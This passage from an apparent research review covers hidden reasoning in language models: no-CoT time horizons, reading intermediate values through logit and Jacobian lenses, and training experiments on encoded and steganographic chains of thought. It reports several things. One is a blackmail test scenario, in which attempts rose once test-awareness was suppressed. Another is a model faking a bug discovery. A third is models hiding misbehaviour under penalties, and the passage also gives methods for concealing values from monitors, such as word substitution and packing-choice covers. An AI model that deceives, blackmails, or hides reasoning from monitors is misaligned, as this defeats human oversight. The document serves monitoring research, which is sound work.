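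Filler placed before the question did not help on these tasks, which suggests that the models use the extra positions to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues also decoded intermediate values from the internal states at those positions. But in the multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues found a gain even when the filler had no access to the question, which suggests that filler helps for some other reason. Probably both happen, and we can't tell from the size of a gain how much of it comes from computation.

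### Competition problems and human minutes

Multi-hop questions test a narrow range of abilities. A broader measure is based on how long tasks take people. Testers collect mathematics competition problems, estimate how long a skilled person needs for each, and make the model answer immediately. They then fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the problems get longer. The model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon is the human solving time at which the curve passes 50%. If a model solves 80% of two-minute problems, 50% of ten-minute problems and 20% of fifty-minute problems, its horizon is ten minutes.

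The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the horizon of the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.6 minutes and that of the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at 30.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both figures.

AISI warns that the estimate for Astra may be inflated by contamination, since some of the problems may have been in its training data. This matters more here than in an ordinary maths test because a model that remembers an answer needs no steps to reach it, so a half-hour problem becomes as easy as a two-minute one.

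*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a forum post by another group, gives a second estimate. The group had already published a collection of tests in its paper *Think Fast*, and could run 37 of them on Astra, on subjects from chess to computer security. Astra got 77% of competition maths problems right without written reasoning, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Its time horizon on these problems alone was about 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41. This agrees well with AISI's figure but doesn't rule out contamination, because leaked competition problems could have raised both estimates.

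The method starts to become unreliable when applied to the tests as a whole. Locating the 50% point requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, including some with long tasks, but only 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle that people solve quickly. The curve is therefore almost flat, and the 50% point could be nearly anywhere.

In response, the researchers added ten imaginary tests, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate depends heavily on this choice.

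| Short-answer tests included | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| The 31 real ones | 150 minutes, with no upper limit to the range |
| The 31 real ones and ten imaginary failures | 19 minutes (range 8 minutes to 1 hour) |
| Only the real ones on which Astra's score still varies | 9 minutes |

They settle on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. One critic replied in the comments that nothing in the data supports a score of zero on longer tasks. The critic argued that Astra might well manage half of a new set of two-to-four-hour tasks, and that one could safely say only that its horizon, if it has one, is above 8 minutes. The post's sensitivity checks support the objection about the upper end of the range. With one imaginary test instead of ten, the estimate exceeds an hour and the range extends past a week.

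These estimates are based on a 50% success rate, so they don't imply that Astra is reliable on tasks of such lengths. A model can solve half of the tasks that take a person half an hour and still fail a fifth of those that take two minutes. At an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon is between one and two minutes, with or without the imaginary tests.

The trend is therefore much less certain than figures like 3.6 and 30.9 suggest. *Think Fast*, which used data on models from 2019 to April 2026, estimated 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a range of 50 seconds to 62 minutes that includes most of the estimates for Astra. But a direct comparison leaves little doubt that Astra improved on GPT-5.5. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 tests, and its average gain was 19.5 percentage points. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Astra scored 55% and GPT-5.5 scored 1%. Astra also made no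 mistakes in a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops.

The group's median forecast in that paper was that no-CoT horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If AISI's estimate is anywhere near right, Astra got there in September 2026. One model can't establish a new growth rate, but the forecast was clearly too slow.

Filler still helps Astra, although the model starts from a much higher level. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 raised its accuracy on competition maths by 12.4 points, and extending them to 1,000 raised it no further. But on a numerical test of strategic scheming, adding the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered its accuracy by 14 points. A developer who tests a model only without filler may therefore underestimate its ability on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

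### From a score to ordinary work

A competition problem may take a person half an hour because the first three approaches fail. A model that recognises the type of problem may need only a few steps in sequence, with much of the work done in parallel. A correct answer to such a problem therefore doesn't imply a long hidden chain of dependent steps, and Astra's score is compatible with the limits on depth. A larger model, more practice at quick answers, a change of architecture or leaked problems could each have contributed to the jump in score from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and the score doesn't show which did.

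Wrong answers can also mislead. Greenblatt asked Gemini 3 Pro to add up six remembered numbers, such as ages at death and atomic numbers. The correct sums had a median of 288, and 75% of the model's answers came within 10 of the correct one. Most people would say that a model that is off by four nearly solved the problem, but its answer is scored as wrong. When he compared ten three-hop questions that Gemini got right with ten that it got wrong, he saw no strong pattern. For example, Gemini correctly answered the question about Pushkin and the state flower but missed one about Chekhov's age at death and the number of counties in a state.

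It is also uncertain whether models use this ability without being prompted. In ordinary work a reasoning model is free to write out its steps, and training has rewarded it for doing so when that led to better answers. The closest test of spontaneous use, by Brauer and colleagues, still prompted the model to use filler. They showed Kimi K2.5 some examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It then wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25.

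Greenblatt gives the scores with filler as his main results because a model doing real tasks usually produces plenty of other tokens that could serve the same purpose. This is plausible, but his experiments don't test it. Counting to 300 uses little of a model's capacity, while writing a real report or program uses more.

Even if models do reason this way at work, it isn't obvious what multi-hop scores show about dangerous reasoning. A reader of Greenblatt's post asked when a model planning sabotage would need to connect facts it had never seen together. The reply was that the facts would be much more closely associated than those in the test, and that multi-hop questions are interesting mainly as a sign of a general weakness in what a model can do in one pass. If so, a low score offers limited reassurance, because real plans may combine facts that are easier to connect.

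One reader of the post on Astra's no-CoT time horizon thought that even four minutes of planning would let a model consider whether it wanted to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help. Another disagreed, saying that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to plan an escape or get past good monitors if the company was moderately competent. Both assume that a time horizon measured on test problems also applies to planning, which is doubtful because Astra's abilities are so uneven. Its horizon is about 15 seconds on KenKen and 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from a record of actions.

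Open-ended questions about strategic scheming test the concern more directly, and Astra scored 85% on them, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5. But the model writes a longer answer in that test, so it can do some of its thinking in the answer, where a monitor would see it.

AISI concluded that Astra's abilities could enable it to evade monitoring, which is a weaker claim than some readers of its figure have made. It did not test whether Astra does evade monitoring, and it did not have time to complete tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI found that Astra leaves its chain of thought very short or empty more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In those cases, a monitor depends most on the model being unable to do much without written reasoning.

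## Studies that read intermediate results inside the model

A correct, immediate answer suggests that a model worked something out internally, but doesn't show what it worked out or how. Researchers who can run the model on their own computers can record its internal states at every layer and position and search them for the missing steps.

### The logit lens and patching

To choose a token, a model compares its final internal state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with a state from an earlier layer, as if the model had to choose a token at that point. If h is the internal state and W is the table of stored lists, the logit lens calculates softmax(W · norm(h)), where norm rescales the state.

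This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary at each layer and position. If "35" ranks first at one of the dots in the Mozart question, the state there probably represents Mozart's age at death. The method works because every layer revises the same list of numbers, so the states before the last layer are already partly in the last layer's format. In early layers the format is too different, so the top tokens are often nonsense.

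A number that researchers can read in a model's internal state may play no part in the answer, so they use patching to test whether the model uses it. They run the model on two questions, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93. Elizabeth died at 69, so the second answer is 162. The researchers then copy some internal states from the Elizabeth run into the Mozart run and let the model finish. If 162 becomes more likely, the copied states held information about her age at death, and the model used it.

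### Stevie Wonder and John Lennon

The middle step of a two-hop question is usually a name that researchers can look for. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", that name is Stevie Wonder. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave 45,595 prompts of this kind to three sizes of Llama 2, an open model. In this example, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the phrase so that it no longer referred to him, for example by replacing the song with "Thriller". The name was more probable with the original phrase about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

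To test the second hop, they altered the model's internal state to strengthen Stevie Wonder's name and checked whether its answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly for Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Both hops worked in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types both hops worked in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were no better at the second hop. Yang and colleagues think they may have underestimated the ability, because they looked for the reasoning in a narrow set of places and it is probably more spread out.

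Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, offer an explanation for the weak second hop. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and compared those a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. To find the intermediate name, John Lennon, they used a form of patching. They took the model's internal state at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into another prompt, which lists several names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, the state must have represented him. This method can reveal a name in early layers where the logit lens doesn't show it.

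When a 40-layer Llama 2 model answered correctly, the intermediate name (Lennon, in the example) first appeared at layer 8 on average, and the final answer at layer 17, at the position of the question's last word. The researchers found the intermediate name about as often when the model answered incorrectly (48% of cases) as when it answered correctly (49%), but they found the final answer in only 33% of incorrect cases, compared with 71% of correct ones. The model's failures usually came at the second step, from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

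Biran and colleagues suspect that the second fact is often stored in layers that the computation has already passed. To test this, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position and let the model run on from there. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is an upper bound, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the best pair of layers for each question. If lateness fully explained the errors, the middle name should also appear later when the model fails, but it did so in only four of the six models.

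The explanation fits Greenblatt's finding that Opus 4.5 could take several reasoning steps in a row when the prompt contained the facts, but not when it had to recall them. A model with recurrent depth, or looped model, runs its states through the early layers again, so it might not have this weakness. If it doesn't, the low multi-hop scores of ordinary models would be a poor guide to what looped models can do without writing out their reasoning.

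### An addition done one way and explained another

These studies looked for a known name, but a model may take internal steps that a person wouldn't think to look for. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method breaks a model's internal states into simpler components and maps how they influence one another as the model produces an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, the map showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

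When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from human writing, while it learned to add through practice at predicting answers. The explanation was readable and mathematically sound, but it was not faithful to how the model had calculated the answer. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone. A researcher who looked inside the model only for a carried 1 might have concluded that it wasn't calculating at all. The map of the model's computation may also leave out parts, because it comes from a simplified substitute for the model.

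### Tungsten, carbon and ten dots

Brauer and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of unwritten steps in large open models. They ran DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) on their own machines. They chose four kinds of question with a known intermediate value and recorded the models' internal states at the filler tokens.

| Task | Example | Hidden value | Accuracy without and with filler |
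|---|---|---|---|
| One remembered number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | DeepSeek V3: 54%, 72% |
| Two remembered numbers | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | DeepSeek V3: 21%, 24%; Kimi K2: 27%, 36% |
| Letter of a remembered name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | Chandigarh | DeepSeek V3: 61%, 70%; Kimi K2: 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | da = 81 | DeepSeek V3: 31%, 61%; Kimi K2: 18%, 36% |

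Suppose the question about tungsten and carbon is followed by ten dots. The model has to recall the atomic numbers 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. The published figures for DeepSeek V3 combine 244 correctly answered questions about different pairs of elements, so they show how the model typically reaches such an answer, not how it answered this particular question.

In the prompt, the label "Filler:" stands between the question and the dots. The first number, 74 in this case, is easiest to detect at that label in layer 50, where the logit lens ranked it above all other numbers in 79% of the correct answers. The second number, 6, is easiest to detect at one of the dots in layer 51, where the lens found it in 58% of the correct answers. The sum, 80, is easiest to detect in layer 59, just before the model writes its answer, where the lens found it in 88.5%. The model therefore has both numbers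 in its internal states before the sum appears.

When the model gets such a question wrong, 74 and 6 are usually still present but 80 is missing. The sum was among the two strongest numbers above the filler in 22% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers, but only 2% of its wrong ones. Kimi K2 showed the same contrast. So on this task, the models usually recall the facts but fail to add them. In questions about capital cities, the hidden name was harder to find when the model answered wrongly, which suggests that it had sometimes failed to recall the city. A monitor that read only the wrong answers could not tell these two kinds of failure apart.

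Brauer and colleagues measured the attention between positions to learn how the numbers reach the answer. Without dots, up to 16% of the answer position's attention went to the question. With dots, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while 13% went to the dots when there were ten and 18% when there were a hundred. The dots in turn attended to the question and to one another. In either case, most of the answer position's attention went to the instructions and worked examples.

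They then used patching to test whether the model relies on the information held at the dots. For example, a question about tungsten and carbon could be paired with one about iron and carbon, whose answer is 26 + 6 = 32. Both questions contain carbon, so if states copied from the iron run make 32 more likely, they must have conveyed the first number. The researchers used 405 such pairs with 50 dots. When they copied the states at all 53 filler positions, the other question's answer rose 70 places, from 88th to 18th, among the tokens the model might write. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first number raised it 65 places, while copying the other 41 raised it 12.

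This is good evidence that the model uses the numbers the logit lens found. But even when the researchers replaced all the filler states, the model switched to the other question's answer in only 7% of pairs. With 100 dots, it switched in 13% of pairs on questions like the one about Mozart. On systems of equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of pairs but produced the other question's answer in only 6%, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it redirected it. The filler states don't determine the answer alone, perhaps because the model can still read the original question.

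When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the systems of equations, each value appeared in its internal states just before the model wrote it down. When it wrote dots instead, values from early steps appeared in lower layers and values from later steps in higher ones. The order was the same when the model answered at once, but the dots spread the values over more positions. This agrees with the theory that filler adds width and not depth. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a visual comparison on one task and don't claim that the two algorithms are different.

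### Reading the states without knowing the answer

A monitor would not know in advance to look for 74, which makes finding it harder. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that needs no correct answers and no training. It applies the logit lens at every filler token in the upper half of the model. It then subtracts each token's average score across all the questions, to remove words that always turn up, and adds up the remaining scores. The 50 highest-scoring tokens go to a second language model, which must identify what the first was working on without seeing the question or the answer.

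One such list contained the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "uranium", 93 and 5. The list fits a question about neptunium and boron, whose atomic numbers are 93 and 5. The results below are for questions the models answered correctly, and the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task and model | Hidden value among the top two tokens, no judge | Hidden value among the judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
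| One remembered number, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two remembered numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two remembered numbers, Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a remembered name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a remembered name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

The judge's accuracy fell to about 1% when the researchers gave it the list from a different question, so it was not simply guessing what such questions usually contain. But part of its success on the two-number task may come from recognising the question rather than reading the model's steps. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists, the judge found both of DeepSeek V3's hidden numbers in only 36% of cases. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still found both in 39%. For example, a judge that sees "Neptune"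 in the list can connect it to neptunium, which the question named, and supply the element's atomic number, 93, from its own knowledge.

The systems of equations avoid this problem because their variables have meaningless names and their numbers are random, so the judge has nothing to infer from. It added almost nothing to the 82% that the procedure achieved alone. This result is the study's best evidence that a monitor could read a calculated value that appears nowhere in the text.

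Reasoning training doesn't seem to hide the numbers. In Kimi K2.5, the reasoning model, both numbers were among the top two in 81% of correct answers. But the researchers had suppressed its written reasoning, so the result doesn't show what such a model does internally while it writes a chain of thought.

All four tasks have an intermediate step that is a single number or name, and the researchers knew what kind of value to expect. In the addition tasks, they also told the judge how many numbers to look for. When they told it to expect a city, its accuracy on capitals rose by up to 13 points. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token, and the method can't detect a computation carried out in the attention pattern. The models also had no incentive to hide what they were doing. Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to simple tasks of this kind and leave open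 whether the method would work on a model that had learned to make its internal activity look harmless.

### Unspoken words in Claude

Anthropic has applied a related method to its own closed models, including in tests of their behavior. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the "Jacobian lens", mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens corrects for the difference in format between earlier layers and the last one. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the internal state affects the final layer at the same position and later positions. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a table J that translates the layer's states into the final format. The readout is then softmax(W · norm(Jh)), the same formula as before with J added.

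Because the average covers later positions, the highest-ranked tokens are words that the state makes the model more likely to write, either next or later. Brauer and colleagues tried this lens on DeepSeek V3's additions and found the same numbers in the same places as with the logit lens, with accuracies within two points. The main advantage of this lens is in earlier layers, where the logit lens is less reliable.

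For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude's middle layers represented "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the state that represents "spider" for the part that represents "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this redirected the answer on 70% of 50 two-hop questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

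The model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number. Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the numbers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. If exchanging the animals worked only because the representation of a spider already includes the number 8, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

The intermediate results of longer chains can also appear in order. In a single forward pass, Opus 4.5 correctly gave 49 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which takes three dependent steps. In its internal states, 21 became the top-ranked token about 71% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 a little later and 49 near the end.

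Another experiment addresses the worry that a model could think about one thing while writing about another. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. The copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation. The experiment shows that the model can do this when instructed, but not that it does so unprompted. The model could hold two concepts in mind at once, but had difficulty with a multi-step sum while also holding an unrelated concept.

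The representations that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal states, with about 25 tokens active at a time, but they seem to matter more than that share suggests. On 90 two-hop questions, the researchers split the representation of each middle step into a part the lens could express in words and a remainder. Swapping the first part redirected the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when they also prevented the remainder from influencing the words in later layers.

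Written reasoning can partly replace these representations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest ones across a range of layers, the model could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions, but it got almost no two-hop questions right. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers take this to mean that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to keep in its internal states.

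A monitor can't assume that a step is absent just because the lens doesn't show it. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. But the lens showed numbers only when the researchers asked about the line length. The lens can also show a concept that the model isn't using for the task. When Claude continued a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish", but Claude kept writing in Spanish after the researchers replaced that concept with "French".

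### Signs of intent

A monitor would mostly look for plans and motives, not arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario in which an AI assistant with access to a company's emails learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. While the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the situation as a test.

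The researchers then suppressed 28 tokens of the latter kind. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested dropped from 71% to 3%, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The unwritten recognition had therefore affected the model's behavior. But the words "leverage" and "threat" had also appeared in the unaltered model, which never attempted blackmail, so a monitor that flagged such words would have raised a false alarm. A list of words shows what the model is representing, but not whether it is considering an action, rejecting it or merely understanding the emails.

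The readout was more informative in a case involving Opus 4.6. After failing to find a bug in a piece of software, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that sounded deceptive. An internal monitor could therefore have given an earlier warning than a monitor reading the text. Researchers studying a known incident can tell which words mattered, but a monitor watching ordinary work would have to pick them out from many harmless ones.

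Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal states even when nobody interrupted it, and its behaviour improved. Suppressing those words undid most of the improvement, so they were affecting its behaviour. The experiment shows that developers can alter internal representations by training only what a model says, and other training could do this unintentionally. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might practise a harmful behaviour until that behaviour no longer involves representations the lens can read.

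### Who can look inside

A model's reasoning steps may still be readable when it doesn't write them down. Researchers have read single numbers, names and some short chains of reasoning inside models, and shown that the models use them. This weakens the case for written reasoning if that case rests on the claim that nothing else can be inspected. But none of these studies has recovered a long hidden plan, and only Anthropic's dealt with anything like a motive.

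Reading internal states also requires access that most observers don't have. Anyone with enough hardware can examine DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, because their developers have published the weights. Brauer and colleagues used three or four high-end graphics processors and stored about 50 megabytes of internal states for each question. Outside researchers can't run these tests on Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's closed models unless the developer provides the internal states. A customer or regulator who receives only text would have to rely on the developer's report of what the states contained. This affects whether internal readouts could satisfy a rule requiring readable reasoning, since anyone can check a chain of thought once the developer shows it to them.

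## Training experiments on encoded and concealed reasoning

A published chain of thought helps readers only if its words mean what they appear to mean. Several groups have studied how easily a model can learn to use words in another way, mostly by deliberately training it to do so. Their results are easy to misread because hiding information in text is a different skill from using that text to reason.

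The three abilities are hiding a known message, reasoning in an unreadable code such as "zil mur", and reasoning steganographically, as in the sentences about roses.

These abilities threaten monitoring to different degrees. A hidden message can pass on what a model has already worked out, for instance to another copy of itself, but doesn't let it think for longer. Encoded reasoning does, but the strange text alerts the monitor. Only steganographic reasoning would let a model think at length without a monitor noticing. Schulz and colleagues tested all of these abilities side by side in 2026. Earlier papers had mostly tested only one, sometimes under a name that suggested another.

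### A taught code and penalised words

Roger and Greenblatt used their code of 18 stock sentences to raise the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers that agreed with the user's politics from 54% to 80%. That is an average over six training runs, in two of which the model didn't learn to use the code accurately. The researchers supplied 2,000 worked examples, so the result shows that a model can use a code it has been taught, but not that it would invent one.

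artkpv, in *artkpv's shortform*, a survey of this literature on a discussion forum, disputes that this was encoded reasoning at all. On this view, the model works out the user's politics and then looks up a matching sentence, so the text only stores a result. But the model improved only when the sentence matched the election year, so the sentence must have contributed something. The objection is right that the model stored only one value, which is far from a long chain of hidden steps.

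Roger and Greenblatt also proposed a defence in which a second model rewrites each stretch of reasoning before the first model reads it back. The rewriting should remove anything stored in the exact wording while keeping the plain meaning. To test this, they wrote programs that hid as much information as possible in a text and measured how much remained after the rewriting. They count a text as carrying about 15 bits if a 30-bit message comes through intact half the time and is otherwise scrambled.

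Rewriting nearly always left less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A choice among 18 election years takes about 4.2 bits, so at 3 bits per kilobyte a model would need roughly 1.4 kilobytes of text to store one year.

The rewriting model has to be too weak to recognise and preserve the encoding, so Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's text. On maths problems, the rewritten text kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality. On general requests, quality fell by about 8%. They expect more trouble with computer code, where a weak model may fail to distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones. The defence could greatly reduce quality if the best models become much more capable than the best model developers can trust to rewrite their text.

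Rewriting a model's reasoning can also show whether the model depends on the exact wording. Roger and Greenblatt cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which models did just as well on maths and logic problems after their reasoning was rewritten, so those models were probably not using a hidden code.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when training penalised a model for revealing misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the model kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it. This result is one of the main experimental reasons for the rule that developers shouldn't grade a model's reasoning. But as Schulz and colleagues point out, Baker's team did not show that the model used the altered text to compute anything. The model may simply have left out its real reasons.

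Joey Skaf and colleagues studied this question later in 2025 in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They gave a model a task that it needed written reasoning to solve, and penalised it when a monitor found particular words in that reasoning. The monitor searched only for those words. The model substituted other words and solved the task in the same way as before. When the researchers altered the written reasoning, accuracy fell from 98% to 55–56%, so the model was relying on the substitutes. The model also found substitutes for names that had not come up in training.

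However, only one of three training runs on a coin-flip task converged, and the monitor was unusually easy to evade. Schulz and colleagues describe the resulting text as still legible, which suggests that a monitor reading for meaning might have understood it.

Researchers have given these results conflicting names. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026), a study of steganography in 34 models, uses "steganographic" only for text that hides information and also conceals that it is doing so. By that standard, Skaf and colleagues showed "ciphered" rather than steganographic reasoning. Karpov calls what Baker's team found "gaslighting", meaning a justification made up afterwards that contains no hidden information.

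| Study | What the model did | Name used in the study | What it demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and Greenblatt | Stored one value in an ordinary-looking sentence and used it | Encoded reasoning | One concealed step, taught by example |
| Baker and colleagues | Kept misbehaving and stopped saying so | Obfuscation | Unfaithful text, with no sign of a code |
| Skaf and colleagues | Reasoned with substitutes for penalised words | Steganographic chain of thought | Encoded reasoning with a simple code |

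### Testing the abilities separately

Schulz and colleagues had a model answer an ordinary question while also tracking a running sum or the ball in a shell game, hiding each intermediate value in the text of its answer. To test hidden messaging alone, they supplied the values, so that the model only had to hide them. To test encoded reasoning alone, they removed the ordinary question and let the model write openly in a code.

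The researchers switched off the chain of thought and studied the model's answers because models have limited control over what they write in a chain of thought. A failure there might reflect poor control rather than an inability to reason in hidden form.

A second model, GPT-5-mini, read each text without knowing the code and rated how suspicious it seemed from 1 to 10. Texts that scored 3 or less counted as inconspicuous. The researchers also measured how well each model did on the running sum or shell game when it answered immediately and when it reasoned in plain words. A model that does no better with a code than when it answers immediately hasn't shown that it is reasoning in the code.

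The researchers used three methods to elicit each ability: prompting models with instructions and worked examples, training them by reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning them on texts in which a program had already placed the right values. Fine-tuning gives models the most help because they never have to discover the behaviour for themselves.

| | Hiding a known message | Reasoning in an unreadable format | Reasoning in ordinary-looking text |
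|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with the shell game | Several models did it accurately and inconspicuously | Only GPT-5.5 beat its score without reasoning | No model beat its score without reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100 training steps | Almost immediate | 69% of values correct after 760 steps (chance is 50%) |
| Fine-tuning | 300 to 2,100 steps | 200 steps or fewer | 900 to 10,200 steps, or not learned |

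When prompted to reason in ordinary-looking text, the models typically got the first few values right and guessed the rest. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models worked out those first values internally and then wrote them down, which is only messaging. The model they trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, failed in the same way. It did no better when it could design its own code, getting 54–59% of the values right, compared with 98–99% for encoded reasoning and messaging.

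Encoded reasoning was easy to train but hard to elicit by prompting, and only GPT-5.5 benefited when prompted to use it. This fits an earlier study by Guo and colleagues. Karpov reports that the study tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found that the models could not reason well in them. The code used by Schulz and colleagues had to represent only a few values, so their training result doesn't imply that a model could easily learn to reason through a whole argument in cipher.

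Fine-tuning produced steganographic reasoning in six of the eleven combinations of model and task. In those six, models needed between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps to learn steganographic reasoning as to learn steganographic messaging. On the running sum, Qwen3.6 learned messaging in 500 steps and reasoning in 10,200. After 10,000 steps, gpt-oss-120B had not learned steganographic reasoning on the running sum, but it learned it on the shell game in 1,900. The two tasks used different codes, so this difference doesn't show which task is harder to hide.

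Some of the failures don't show whether more training would have helped. In two of the five, training stopped after only twice as many steps as messaging had taken. In one of these, the largest model, Inkling (975 billion parameters), was still performing close to chance after 2,000 steps, but a smaller model from the same family had needed 3,000 to learn the same task. Inkling's result is therefore weak evidence that the difficulty persists in larger models.

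When the ability developed, it did so suddenly. Qwen3.6 first got a complete sequence of nine values right at step 4,300, and its accuracy stayed below 10% until about step 9,500. It then passed 90% within roughly 900 steps. A developer who tested the model shortly before this rise would have found almost no sign of the ability.

Schulz and colleagues suspect that the model has too much to do in each forward pass. It has to read back the previous value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the ordinary text. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this work. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation.

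### A more convenient cover

The results changed when the ordinary question was a packing problem. The model had to try many combinations of items, add up their weights and values, and report the best one. It could choose which combinations to try, so it could encode information in these choices without disrupting the rest of the answer.

With this cover, GPT-5.5 tracked a value that could be 0 or 1 through 24 changes and got the final value right 92% of the time. It learned to do this from the prompt alone. When it answered immediately, it scored 46%, which is no better than guessing. The other eight models gradually lost track of the value, most within the first few changes.

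Reinforcement learning worked here too. Qwen3.6 recorded every value correctly after about 20 training steps on a shorter version, whereas 760 steps had failed with the other cover. But that training rewarded each hidden value separately, which no ordinary developer would do.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a reward that depended on the final value and the monitor's rating. Qwen3.6 remained near chance. The much larger Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, got the final value right every time by step 30. It also learned to record all the intermediate values, although the reward did not depend on them. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to hidden reasoning emerging because it is useful.

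It is still some way from that, because the prompt explained the code and Qwen3.5 only had to adopt it. Its texts also received an average suspiciousness rating of 5.2, which fell to about 4 by the end but stayed above the researchers' limit for inconspicuous text. They stopped training after 40 steps, while the rating was still falling, so more training might have made the texts less conspicuous.

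The packing problem is artificial, but ordinary work also involves many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues give variable names in a program as an example, and advise monitors to pay particular attention to such choices.

### The NEST study

Karpov's study relied on prompting alone. Only its messaging test, in which the prompt gave the model a sequence of numbers to hide, covered 34 models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, hid 92% of the numbers correctly when the sequence had four digits in total, and got the whole sequence right 54% of the time. It hid 79% of the numbers correctly with eight digits and 12% with fifty.

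Opus 4.5 did better when each number had a single digit, hiding every eight-digit sequence perfectly. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed only about one in a hundred of its single-digit texts. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, so the ability to hide messages seems to be improving.

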